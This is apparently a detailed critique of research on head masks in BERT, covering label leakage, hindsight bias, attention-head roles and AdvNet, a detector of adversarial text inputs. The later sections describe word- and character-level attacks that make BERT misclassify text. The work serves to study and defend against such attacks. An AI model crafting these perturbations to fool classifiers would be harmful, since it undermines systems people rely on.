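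| Head | Contribution, positive review | Contribution, negative review | Gate, positive review | Gate, negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment head | +2 | −2 | up | up |
| Constant head | +1 | +1 | up | down |
| Praise head | +2 | 0 | up | unchanged |
| Complaint head | 0 | −2 | unchanged | up |

The sentiment head helps with both predictions, so its gate rises for both reviews and does not indicate the class. The constant head adds the same amount to every review regardless of its text, yet its gate moves in opposite directions for the two classes. A model with only these two heads would still classify both reviews correctly, but its masks would separate by class only because of the constant head.

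The praise and complaint heads fit Biju and colleagues' interpretation that different classes depend on different heads. The gates on these heads also separate the masks by class, so a scatter plot of the masks can't show which kind of head is responsible for the separation.

The effect doesn't require perfectly constant heads. Suppose that each of 144 heads favours one class on 80% of inputs and the other class on 20%, independently of the other heads and of the model's prediction. After one step, two inputs with the same target class would have gates moving in different directions at about 46 heads on average, compared with about 98 for two inputs with different target classes. A t-SNE plot would probably show two clear clusters.

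If the heads favoured their usual class on only 60% of inputs, the averages would be 69 and 75, and the clusters would probably blur together. A classifier that had learned which class each head usually favours could still identify the target class for about 99% of inputs by combining weak evidence from all 144 gates. Real heads aren't independent, which would probably lower that figure. In this example, the heads' behaviour is unrelated to the prediction, so all the class information in the masks comes from the loss.

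The adversarial plot has the same two explanations. For an adversarial input, the mask is fitted using the class that the model wrongly predicts, so heads that usually favour that class tend to get higher gates. The mask would then fall in that class's cluster even if the attack had worked through entirely different heads.

### Explanations that encode the prediction

A related problem arises in methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few input features, such as pixels or words. *Have We Learned to Explain* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that jointly train a selector, which picks features for each input, and a predictor, which classifies the input from those features alone. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector was in effect classifying the digit and encoding the answer in the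 pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels, so it could not learn to infer the class from the positions of the visible pixels. Given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X reached 11.4% accuracy, close to guessing among ten digits. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections. The pixels REAL-X selected gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

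BERT can't learn such a code in Biju's procedure because its weights stay frozen. But anyone who examines the masks afterwards, in a plot or with a trained classifier, can infer the class from the pattern of gates, much as L2X's predictor inferred the digit from the pixel's position.

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023), a later paper, comes closer to Biju's case because it doesn't depend on training a predictor alongside the selector. It examines explanations computed for one named class, which can leave out features that count against that class and so make it look more likely than it is. In one example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the patient's chance of readmission is 55%. Dropping "denies" could make the chance appear to be 80%.

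Jethani and colleagues distinguish between naming the correct class and naming the predicted one. If the correct class is named, the selected features can predict it better than the complete input does, because the selection itself reveals the class. This can't happen on average when the predicted class is named, but the explanation can still overstate the prediction. Biju's masks can overstate it too, because fitting them can raise the target class's probability above the full model's.

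As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose selecting features that preserve the model's probabilities for all classes. They tested this approach on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge notes. Compared with other methods set to explain the predicted class, it did better on average on the recordings and images but worse on the notes.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a formal definition. A selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose these particular features changes the probability of a label, over and above what the features' values imply. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits, and the selector reveals at most one of them:

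| Bits | What the selector reveals | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first bit is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second bit is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second bit is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

Someone who knows the selector's rule can name the label every time, even though one bit alone can't determine the sum. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that, for a selector to avoid leakage, the probability of each selection must depend only on the values it reveals. Their method meets this condition by revealing features step by step and basing each choice only on what it has already revealed.

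The definition concerns input features, and attention heads differ from these because each head can draw on the whole text. But if we treat the heads' outputs as the features, Biju's procedure clearly breaks the condition, because every gate depends on the target class and on gradients that pass through all 144 heads, including those the final mask removes.

Detecting this kind of encoding is harder than the single-pixel case suggests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that use nothing from the prediction model except its predicted labels. On film reviews, selections of ten tokens, chosen by a likelihood ratio between tokens and labels, reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. The test flags selections as encoding the label when their accuracy falls below a cutoff, and these scored above it.

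In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove that EVAL-X and two other scores can fail to rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They developed a score that ranks them correctly, STRIPE-X, and applied it to a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment. The explanations encoded the sentiment even when the researchers had prompted the model to avoid this.

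### Hindsight bias

Fitting a mask to a known prediction can also remove parts of the computation that the model needed to reach it. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) calls this hindsight bias. The search may find that an input token can be removed without changing the prediction, although the model could not have determined this while processing the input.

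A small network learned to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. It was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have been counting both digits. Yet a search for the smallest part of the sequence that preserved the answer always kept a single digit, because one 8 on its own is enough to produce the answer "more 8s".

De Cao and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to predict, from the network's internal vectors, which tokens it could remove. Because the classifier learns from many sequences, it can't tailor its rule to one known answer. It kept all the 8s and 1s, which matches how the network solves the task. On a question-answering task, masks they fitted to individual inputs were as misleading as the results of an exhaustive search.

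Biju also fits one input at a time, so the same concern applies to heads. For example, a head that detects negation finds none in "a good film" and contributes nothing, so its gate stays near 0.5 and the cutoff may remove it. The full model still needs that head to tell "good" from "not good". A mask can therefore leave out a head that is important across the dataset because the feature it detects is absent from this input.

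Predicting masks from internal vectors reduces hindsight bias but doesn't prevent label leakage. L2X also predicts its selections, and BERT's later layers already contain much of the information that determines the class.

### The case for class-specific heads

Biju and colleagues' interpretation may still be right. A fine-tuned classifier may well rely on different heads for different classes. This is especially plausible on AG News, where sports and business reports use different words and some heads may respond mainly to the vocabulary of one topic.

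Work on image networks gives some support for this. In 2019, Wang and colleagues extracted class-specific subnetworks and found that classes with similar meanings tended to have similar gates. Their fitting procedure was also given the class, but a class's number in the dataset doesn't indicate its meaning, so the similarity must come from the network or the images. Each fit also used as many images from other classes as from its own, so a subnetwork that always gave the same answer would have done badly. Biju's loss, which is computed on a single input, doesn't penalise such a subnetwork.

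Still, similar classes may have similar weights in the network's final layer. Those weights affect every gradient in the fit, so they could make the gates similar even if no channels are specialised. Results for channels in image networks also may not carry over to attention heads in BERT.

Within a cluster, the masks of authentic and adversarial inputs differ moderately. This is further evidence that the masks contain information beyond the class, because all masks in a cluster share the same target class. However, the difference doesn't show that different classes use different heads. Adversarial inputs may have less confident predictions, which produce larger gradients and move the gates further.

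The target class probably accounts for part of the separation in Biju's plots, because it sets the direction of every gate's first step. The size of this effect depends on how consistently BERT's heads favour particular classes, which neither the thesis nor the paper measures.

### Experiments that would decide

The most direct test is to fit two masks to each SST-2 input, one for each class. Researchers could train a classifier on the masks fitted to the class the full model predicts, then apply it to the masks fitted to the other class. If the classifier predicts the class a mask was fitted to, the masks mainly reflect that choice of class, whereas if it predicts the full model's output, they mainly reflect how the model handles the text.

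This test should use the real-valued gates, because there may be no set of heads with which the model predicts the other class. The masks should also be scaled to the same length before they are compared. At $\Delta=2$ the gradients for the two classes differ in size by a factor of 7.4, so without scaling, the distance the gates have moved could reveal which class the model predicted.

Another option is to fit the mask to the same class for every input. Jethani and colleagues point out that explanations for one class are useful for learning what supports that class, provided the same class is used for all inputs. If the target is "positive" for every review, the loss contains no information about which class the model predicted, so any remaining separation by predicted class must come from the texts or the model.

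In the toy model, the constant head's gate would now rise for both reviews and no longer separate them. The praise head's gate would rise only for the positive review, and the complaint head's would fall only for the negative one. But the sentiment head's gate would rise for one review and fall for the other, even though the model uses that head for both. So the gates could separate the classes in this test even if both classes use the same heads. To show that the classes use different heads, researchers would also have to check whether individual heads affect the score on only one class of inputs.

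Researchers can test the fitting procedure itself on randomly initialised models. Jethani and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods for explaining image classifiers produce seemingly acceptable explanations even for models with random weights. For head masks, researchers could give BERT random weights, assign each text a class at random and fit the gates to that class. If the masks still formed clusters by assigned class, the procedure could create such clusters without any learned specialisation. Finding no clusters would be less informative, because heads in a trained model may favour particular classes much more consistently than random ones do.

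It is harder to find an objective that contains no class information. Matching the full model's probabilities, as in Distillation Guided Routing, isn't enough. For two classes, the gradient of that loss, leaving out the penalty, is

$$\bigl(\sigma(\Delta)-P\bigr)\frac{d\Delta}{dg}$$

where $P$ is the full model's probability for the target class. With $P=0.95$ and the earlier values of $\Delta=2$ and $d\Delta/dg=0.5$, the gradient is about $-0.035$. It has the same sign as in Biju's fit, so the gate still moves in the direction that favours the predicted class.

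Researchers could instead fit the gates to BERT's pre-training task of filling in hidden words, whose loss does not use the class. They would first need to train a suitable output layer for the fine-tuned model. If the masks still separated by predicted class, researchers could then repeat the fit on BERT before fine-tuning. Similar clusters there would suggest that the masks reflect differences in vocabulary, which are likely on AG News, rather than anything the model learned about the classification task.

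Researchers could run another test with less computation, because it requires no new masks to be fitted. They could take the binary mask from a positive review and run the model with it on many other reviews. If the model labels nearly all of them "positive", the retained heads mostly push towards that class regardless of the text. If the model still classifies most negative reviews correctly, some of the retained heads respond to the text and help with both predictions.

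## Which heads are kept, and what do they attend to?

Neither the thesis nor the 2022 paper lists the heads that the masks keep. But Biju does examine which tokens each head in BERT-Base attends to (those with the largest attention weights), and assigns each head a role on that basis. This was meant to help explain why the masks keep some heads and drop others.

For one head and one input, Biju takes the pairs of tokens with the top 20% of attention scores and sorts them into five categories:

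- Positional: the two tokens are next to each other.
- Delimiter: at least one of them is a marker that BERT adds at the boundaries of a text.
- Syntactic: the two are grammatically related, like a subject and its verb.
- Task-specific: one of them is highly informative for the task. On SST-2, this means a word whose polarity matches the sentiment of the whole sentence.
- Punctuation: one of them is a punctuation mark.

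BERT adds one marker before the text and a different one after it, as *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) explains. The second marker also separates the two texts when the input is a pair.

A head's role for an input is the most common category among its selected pairs. Biju found that a head's role stays the same across most authentic SST-2 inputs, and so assigned each head its most common role. The share of sentiment heads (the task-specific category) rises in the upper four layers. Biju takes this to confirm that BERT's last layers specialise in the task and that information about word meaning builds up from layer to layer.

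If a head has the same role in two reviews but the mask keeps it for only one, the role alone can't explain the difference. The explanation would also have to involve the review, for example whether it contains words of the kind the head attends to. Biju doesn't report how often roles stay the same. It is also unclear which heads the layer comparison covers, because Biju describes classifying every head, but the chart's caption refers to "important heads".

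### One head on one sentence

As an illustration, take "a sometimes tedious film.", a negative example sentence from Biju and colleagues. Counting each word as one token, the sentence has seven tokens: four words, a full stop and the two markers. Each token assigns a weight to all seven, which gives 49 scores, so the top 20% is about ten pairs. Suppose that for some head these are the following (the choice of pairs is invented):

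| Token | Attends to | Categories that fit |
|---|---|---|
| film | tedious | positional, syntactic, task-specific |
| sometimes | tedious | positional, syntactic, task-specific |
| tedious | film | positional, syntactic, task-specific |
| a | tedious | task-specific |
| full stop | tedious | punctuation, task-specific |
| start marker | tedious | delimiter, task-specific |
| end marker | tedious | delimiter, task-specific |
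| a | film | syntactic |
| film | end marker | delimiter |
| sometimes | end marker | delimiter |

Most of the ten pairs fit several categories, and Biju doesn't state which one takes priority, so the head's label depends on how the pairs are counted. Seven pairs involve "tedious", which suggests a sentiment head. But if each pair counts only towards the first category it fits in Biju's list, this is a delimiter head, with four delimiter pairs, three positional, two task-specific and one syntactic.

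Heads are also more likely to fall into the delimiter category when the text is short. In this sentence, 24 of the 49 possible pairs include a marker, so a head that spread its attention at random would often count as a delimiter head. In a text of 21 tokens, the proportion falls to about 18%.

The pair in which the start marker attends to "tedious" is especially hard to classify. It is a delimiter pair by Biju's definition, but it is also the most direct way for the word's sentiment to reach the prediction, because the classification layer reads only the start marker's final vector. In the last layer, only the start marker's attention can affect the predicted class, because no later step moves information between tokens. Biju's count still gives the other tokens' attention in that layer the same weight.

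### A statistical test for roles

*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) tests each role separately, so a head can have several roles or none. For every token, the paper lists the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to. A local head should attend to tokens within about two positions, a delimiter head to the markers, a syntactic head to grammatically related words, and a block head to tokens in the same sentence rather than in the other sentence of a pair.

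They then compare the average attention on the listed tokens with the average over the whole text. If the text has $n$ tokens, the list $S$ has $|S|$ of them, and $w(t,t')$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $t'$, the score is

$$B(t)=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t'\in S}w(t,t')}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t'}w(t,t')}=\frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{t'\in S}w(t,t')$$

The second form follows because the weights add up to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

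Pande and colleagues assign a role to a head only if its mean score over all inputs is significantly above 3 (one-tailed test, 5% level). They chose 3 because it is the smallest whole number above the average of all scores, about 2.8. The test prevents a few extreme inputs from giving a head a role by chance. In one of their examples, a head averages above 3 but fails the test because its scores vary so much.

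The same threshold is stricter for some roles than for others. In a text of 20 tokens, a head must put 75% of its attention on a five-token neighbourhood to reach a score of 3, but only 30% on two markers. This probably helps explain why delimiter heads are so common in the results.

A head can also pass the test without having the role on most inputs. If a head scored 9 on 300 inputs and 1 on the other 700, its mean would be 3.4, about 3.4 standard errors above the threshold. It would get the role despite showing no sign of it on 70% of inputs. The test therefore can't confirm Biju's observation that roles stay the same from input to input.

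Pande and colleagues applied the test to a BERT-Base model that they had pre-trained themselves and fine-tuned on four tasks, using 1,000 inputs from each. One task was SST-2, and the other three use pairs of texts: MRPC and QQP (detecting paraphrases) and QNLI (deciding whether a passage answers a question). On average, 73.43% of heads were delimiter heads and only 9.37% had no role. An average of 70.9% of syntactic heads were also local heads, with a range of 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. This overlap is unsurprising, since grammatically related words are often close together. Pande and colleagues show the other overlaps in a diagram but don't report the total share of heads with more than one role. They also divided the four main roles into nine narrower ones, and one head on QNLI passed the test for eight of them.

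Heads with several roles are most common in layers 5 to 9 (counting from 0) on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI, but in the early layers on QQP. Syntactic heads occur in nearly every layer and are most common in layers 6 to 8. In the last three layers, the delimiter role is often the only one found. Pande (2021), in a short summary of the study under the same title, adds that heads attending to the start marker are in the early layers and those attending to the end marker are in the later ones.

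This may not conflict with Biju's finding that sentiment heads become more common near the top, because Pande and colleagues had no category for sentiment words. A head that attended to them would be classified as delimiter, local or syntactic, or not classified at all. They also found that fine-tuning reduces attention to the end marker in the final four layers, while the earlier layers change little. On SST-2, some of that attention may shift to sentiment words, which would fit Biju's result. Classifying the same model's heads with Biju's categories before and after fine-tuning would show whether it does.

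### Sentence pairs and less consistent masks

Biju and colleagues' adversarial detector, which takes the masks as input, does worse on tasks such as RTE and MRPC, where the model has to compare two sentences. To explain this, they cite a study by Pande and colleagues, which they say showed that heads have separate roles on simple tasks but overlapping roles on complex ones. The thesis treats this overlap as the reason for the weaker results. The 2022 paper presents it as a hypothesis, suggesting that if heads have several roles, the masks may vary widely even among authentic inputs.

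The results in *The heads hypothesis* only weakly support this contrast between simple and complex tasks, which the paper itself doesn't draw. The scores for the local and syntactic roles are slightly less correlated on SST-2 (0.73) than on the three pair tasks (0.78 to 0.85), which fits the contrast. However, the heads with several roles are in the same middle layers on SST-2 as on MRPC and QNLI.

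Block heads can occur only on pair tasks, but they hardly overlap with local or syntactic heads. Their number is also uncertain. By the formula above, the block score averaged over all tokens of a two-sentence text can't exceed 2, because each sentence contributes at most $n$ to the sum. Pande and colleagues must have combined the tokens in another way or counted padding for heads to pass a threshold of 3, but they don't describe this step.

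Detection accuracy also doesn't closely track whether a task uses single texts or pairs. Biju and colleagues report 86% on QNLI, a pair task, but only 81% on IMDb, which consists of single film reviews. Neither work measures how much masks vary on any task, so the idea that overlapping roles lead to variable masks remains untested.

### High attention, small contribution

All of these roles are based on attention weights, which determine only part of what a head adds to the model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at token $i$ as

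$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's slice of the layer's output matrix. The contribution of token $j$ is the product $w_{ij}f(x_j)$. If "film" attends to the end marker with weight 0.8 and to "tedious" with weight 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4, then their contributions have lengths 0.4 and 0.8. "Tedious" contributes twice as much as the marker with a quarter of the attention weight.

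Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in pre-trained BERT-Base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Full stops, commas and the two markers received large attention weights but generally contributed little. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the end marker, so heads that gave it more attention tended to have shorter vectors for it. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

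These results support an idea from *What Does BERT Look At?*, that a head attends to the end marker when nothing in the text is relevant to it. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, but it can put that weight on a token that adds little. Many of the delimiter heads in both classifications may therefore often contribute little. However, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, describes the markers' functions as poorly understood. It warns against leaving them out of an analysis if attention to them affects the model's predictions.

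Vector length is only a partial measure of influence. A short vector can matter if it points in a direction that later layers are sensitive to, and two long vectors can cancel out. The measurements also come from a model that wasn't fine-tuned, so they may not hold for the final layers of a sentiment classifier.

Researchers had already debated whether attention explains predictions in older text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then apply a single attention layer. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". When Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights with ones that emphasised "was", the prediction stayed at 0.01. On SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, attention weights correlated only moderately with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance (rank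 correlation of about 0.4).

That correlation rose to 0.69 when they replaced the recurrent part with a simpler one that processes each word separately, probably because a recurrent network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the weight at a position no longer reflects attention to a single word. BERT also mixes information between tokens, and does so in every layer. By the upper four layers, the vector at "film" may already contain information from "tedious", so a head could use the sentiment word without attending to its position.

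A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), showed that on some datasets a model with fixed attention weights does as well as one that learns them. If attention hardly matters for a task, changing the weights without changing the prediction doesn't show that attention fails as an explanation on tasks where it does matter. As a stricter test, the reply proposes training a whole model to make similar predictions with different attention weights.

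In their 2026 review, Kadem and Zheng use this debate to distinguish plausible explanations, which match human expectations, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model uses. They regard attention patterns as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the heads. Biju's sentiment heads are plausible, since we would expect a sentiment classifier to use words like "tedious". To test whether the model relies on these heads, researchers could remove them from the upper layers and compare the effect with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers.

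Biju and colleagues also found that predictions didn't change significantly when they switched off the retained heads in the final layers and switched on the dropped ones. This suggests that the model can do without the particular upper-layer heads a mask keeps. But some of the heads they switched on may also have been sentiment heads, so the model may still need heads of this kind.

### Retention, overlap and a possible common core

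Biju's role analysis omits the figures that would connect roles to masks. Neither the thesis nor the 2022 paper reports how often each head is retained, how many retained heads two inputs from the same class share, or whether retained heads have different roles from dropped ones. These figures are easy to compute once the masks exist.

The overlap between masks should be compared with a chance baseline. Two random masks that each keep 30 of 144 heads share about 6 on average. The baseline is higher if masks tend to keep more heads in some layers than in others. For example, if every mask keeps four heads in each of six layers and one in each of the other six, two masks with heads chosen at random within each layer share 8.5 on average. To support the claim that each class has its own heads, masks would also have to overlap more within a class than between classes.

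A common core of heads that serves all inputs would be easy to see in the masks. Suppose every mask contains the same 15 heads plus 15 drawn at random from the other 129. Two masks would then share about 17 heads, and each head outside the core would appear in about 12% of masks.

The evidence on such a core is indirect. In Michel's pruning experiment on MNLI, a fixed set of about 86 heads was enough for nearly all inputs on which the full model was right. But most of Biju's masks keep fewer than half that many heads. A fixed set that small can work after retraining, but this doesn't show that the original model has a core of that size.

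*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) identifies the most important heads for each of five tasks and measures how removing them affects performance. It finds that heads specialise by task in several pre-trained Transformers. This makes a single core set of heads for all tasks less likely, but inputs from the same task could still share one.

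Even if the masks did share a core of heads, those heads might not process the text in an important way. Zero ablation also removes any constant vector that a head adds to every input, so the masks might keep some heads only for that vector. The rule that each layer must keep at least one head could also add the same head to many masks, if one head usually has the largest gate in its layer. Researchers could check the first possibility by applying mean ablation to the core heads. If the predictions stay the same, the model needed only the constant part of their output.

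## Do adversarial inputs produce different masks?

Adversarial inputs, texts altered slightly to make the model misclassify them, tend to get different masks from authentic inputs. Biju and colleagues trained a detector, AdvNet, to tell the two apart using only the 144 gate values. It was right on 66.4% to 83.1% of texts, depending on the task, while guessing would give about 50%. But the model misclassified every adversarial input in the study and classified every authentic one correctly, so the masks may differ because of errors in general rather than attacks.

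### What AdvNet receives

For BERT-Base, AdvNet receives 161 numbers per text. The largest group is the 144 real-valued gates. (The thesis uses the gates themselves and the 2022 paper uses the underlying numbers $p$, which rank the heads in the same order.)

A second group comes from disturbing the subnetwork. Biju and colleagues reason that an attack depends on the exact network it was made to fool, so changing the network should often undo it. They take the binary mask $g^b$ and reverse it in the middle four of the 12 layers:

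$$g^{f}_{ji}=\begin{cases}1-g^{b}_{ji} & \text{in the middle four layers}\\ g^{b}_{ji} & \text{in the other eight}\end{cases}$$

They chose the middle layers because earlier research had linked these layers to grammar and found that their heads often have several roles. Flipping either the first or the last layers changed few predictions for both kinds of input.

Flipping mostly adds heads. Suppose a mask keeps 30 heads, 10 of them among the 48 in the middle layers. Flipping removes those 10 and adds the other 38, so the flipped subnetwork has 58 heads. If the prediction changes, either the missing heads or the added ones could be responsible. Researchers could separate the two effects by removing the 10 without adding any, and then adding the 38 without removing any. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports such a test.

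AdvNet gets four numbers from the flipped subnetwork: the target class, the class it now predicts, its confidence, and whether the two classes match. As an example of the intended effect, BERT-Small, a smaller version of BERT, classifies the review with "astuonding" and "lcoales" as negative, but flipping the mask changes the prediction back to positive. The correctly spelled review is classified as positive both before and after the flip.

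The last 13 numbers describe how the prediction changes from layer to layer. Biju and colleagues attach a small classifier to each of the first 11 layers and train it to predict the class from that layer's output, with all heads on and BERT's weights frozen. They then run the text with the flipped mask and record the 11 predicted classes, how many match the target class, and how often the prediction changes between consecutive layers.

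AdvNet is a small neural network. Two convolutional layers slide along the list of features, processing three neighbouring numbers at a time, and two fully connected layers combine the results. This design suits images better than attention heads, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and neighbours in the list may have nothing in common.

Generating adversarial inputs takes a lot of computation, so Biju and colleagues enlarge the training set with CutMix, a technique from image recognition. CutMix joins pieces of several feature lists and mixes their labels in proportion to the length of each piece. If the first 100 features come from an authentic input and the remaining 61 from an adversarial one, the label is 38% adversarial.

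### How often flipping changes the prediction

If the reasoning behind flipping is right, predictions should change more often for adversarial inputs. On seven of the ten tasks they do:

| Task | Authentic inputs whose prediction changes (%) | Adversarial inputs whose prediction changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 12.3 | 34.2 |
| Yelp | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| IMDb | 0.33 | 2.18 |
| AG News | 6.6 | 22.8 |
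| MRPC | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| SNLI | 2.83 | 96.0 |
| MNLI | 11.0 | 24.8 |
| RTE | 24.5 | 22.2 |
| QQP | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| QNLI | 5.7 | 1.0 |

The gap is large on SST-2, AG News and MNLI, but on IMDb the rates reflect only a handful of texts. On RTE, QQP and QNLI, predictions are less stable for authentic inputs. The use of text pairs in these three tasks doesn't explain the reversal, since MRPC, SNLI and MNLI also use them. Predictions for adversarial inputs are therefore not generally less stable under flipping.

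The SNLI figure of 96.0% is probably a mistake. If it were right, a detector that flagged every text whose prediction changes would be correct about 97% of the time on a balanced test set. AdvNet receives this information, yet it reaches only 57.91% on SNLI with the four flip features alone and 82.50% with all features. A rate of 9.6% would fit these scores much better, but the thesis and the paper both print 96.0.

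Predictions from the individual layers also differ between adversarial and authentic inputs. Averaged over the tasks, more than two layers disagree with the target class for 52.5% of adversarial inputs and 23.1% of authentic ones. However, these features hardly depend on the mask. In the thesis, Biju also computed them from the full model, with nothing masked or flipped. Combined with the other two groups of features, this version came within 2.4 percentage points of the original on all seven tasks tested and did slightly better on RTE.

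### Detection accuracy

Biju and colleagues tested AdvNet on ten tasks, four with single texts (SST-2, IMDb, AG News and Yelp restaurant reviews) and six with pairs of texts. In RTE and SNLI, as in MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The adversarial inputs come from 11 types of attack, seven that change whole words and four that change characters. The researchers used 70% of the texts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

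The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, AdvNet was trained on three quarters of the attack types and tested on the rest.

| Task | Gates only | All features | Best other method | Unseen attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.9 | 90.7 | 77.6 | 82.7 |
| Yelp | 80.2 | 87.7 | 82.5 | 77.8 |
| IMDb | 74.5 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 77.4 |
| AG News | 83.1 | 91.8 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| MRPC | 76.4 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 81.5 |
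| QQP | 66.4 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| QNLI | 79.7 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 75.7 |
| RTE | 74.4 | 80.4 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| SNLI | 80.8 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| MNLI | 67.0 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 67.0 |

The gates are the most informative group of features. On their own, the flip features give 51.3% to 76.4% accuracy, and the layer-wise features give 55.5% to 66.0%. Adding both groups to the gates raises accuracy by about seven percentage points on average.

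These scores come from real-valued gates, so we can't tell from them whether adversarial inputs keep different heads. Biju and colleagues tested binary masks, but only together with the other two groups of features. In the thesis, switching from real-valued to binary masks lowers accuracy on SST-2 from 90.74% to 82.23%, and leaving out CutMix lowers it to 85.59%. The 2022 paper gives the two lower figures the other way round, as it does for the other tasks, so one of the tables must have its labels reversed. Either way, the binary mask loses information. Neither work reports the accuracy with the binary mask alone, how many heads it keeps for adversarial inputs, or which heads they are.

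The detector's design may matter less than Biju's thesis suggests. On SST-2, logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reaches 84.25%, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reaches 87.07%. AdvNet reaches 90.74%, but without CutMix it reaches 85.59% or 82.23%, depending on which of the thesis's tables is right. Biju doesn't say whether the other classifiers were also trained with CutMix data. With features from BERT-Small, a random forest scores 80.27% and AdvNet 78.57%, although Biju concludes that AdvNet outperforms all the other classifiers.

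AdvNet does better with BERT-Base than with BERT-Small on every task. The paper reports an average difference of 10.76 points, but its table gives 9.7. Biju and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models have more distinct roles. A simpler possibility, which the thesis mentions, is that the larger model supplies more features. The results can't show a trend with model size because they cover only two models, each with separate adversarial inputs.

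### Unseen attacks and small test sets

Biju and colleagues tested the AdvNet detector on attack types missing from its training data. When trained on three quarters of the attack types, it outperformed existing methods on five of ten datasets, although they state that it did so on most. With half the types it did so on only two, and with a quarter its accuracy on unseen types dropped to between 57% and 67%.

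They attribute most of this drop to the smaller training set, because accuracy on unseen attack types is about the same as on all types together. This is reasonable, but another of their experiments counts against it. AdvNet still beat the existing methods on most tasks when trained on 40% of the examples. Training on half the attack types should supply more examples than that, yet the results are worse. The variety of attacks in the training data therefore probably matters too, although this doesn't explain why accuracy also falls on the types AdvNet has seen.

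Many of the differences are small given the size of the test sets. On IMDb, AdvNet beats the next-best method by 1.3 points. IMDb has 321 adversarial inputs. With an equal number of authentic ones, as in the thesis, the test set would contain about 128 texts, and the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

Results for single attack types are weaker still, since the IMDb test set has only about six adversarial inputs per type. Yet the paper reports scores such as 0.76 and 0.96, and its 11 IMDb scores would together require well over 100 texts. Those texts must include authentic inputs or texts from outside the test set, but the paper doesn't specify which.

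The total number of adversarial inputs is also unclear. Biju and colleagues report 5,686, and Sriram, Biju and colleagues repeat that figure on the project's web page, but the paper's counts for the ten tasks add up to 6,243.

### The comparison with other methods

Biju and colleagues claim an average improvement of about 7.5 points over the best existing methods, though the scores in their table work out to 8.2. Whether the methods are comparable matters more than the size of the gain.

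FGWS, a rival method, replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the model's confidence drops. On Yelp, it reaches 89.21% in the thesis, ahead of AdvNet's 87.68%, but only 78.36% in the 2022 paper. The researchers replaced two of the 11 attack types between the two works, and FGWS's performance depends on the attack. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran FGWS on Yelp, and its F1 score ranged from 72.5 to 89.5 across attacks. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are adversarial with the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags.) Attacks that delete words or change their order also give FGWS little to detect, because they don't introduce rare words.

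AdvNet's own scores hardly changed between the thesis and the paper. On seven of the eight shared tasks, they are identical to two decimals, even though the attack types differ and five of the seven have a different number of adversarial inputs. Such matches would be very unlikely on new test sets, so the paper may have kept AdvNet's scores from the old set of attacks. If the other methods' scores come from the new set, part of AdvNet's lead comes from the difference in test data.

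On six of the ten tasks, the best method other than AdvNet is FreeLB, which trains the model to resist small changes to its word vectors but doesn't detect adversarial texts. The paper doesn't explain how it calculates a detection accuracy for FreeLB. In the thesis, Biju scores two similar training methods by the share of adversarial inputs that the model classifies correctly. If the paper does the same, its FreeLB and AdvNet figures measure different things.

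Biju and colleagues also compare AdvNet with certified robustness training, which proves for each text that no word substitution from a given list can change the prediction. On word-substitution attacks on IMDb, AdvNet's figure is 87% and the certified figure is 75%. But the certified figure holds for every substitution on the list, while AdvNet's holds only for the attacks in the test set.

### Heads that attend to the altered words

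To explain why the masks differ, Biju classified the heads by role again, this time on adversarial SST-2 inputs, and added a category for heads that attend mainly to the altered part of the text. When an attack inserted a random word, for example, several heads across the layers attended strongly to it. More than 30% of the heads in the middle layers fell into the new category. Biju concludes that this abnormally high attention causes the unusual gate values, and that flipping the middle layers works by disrupting that attention.

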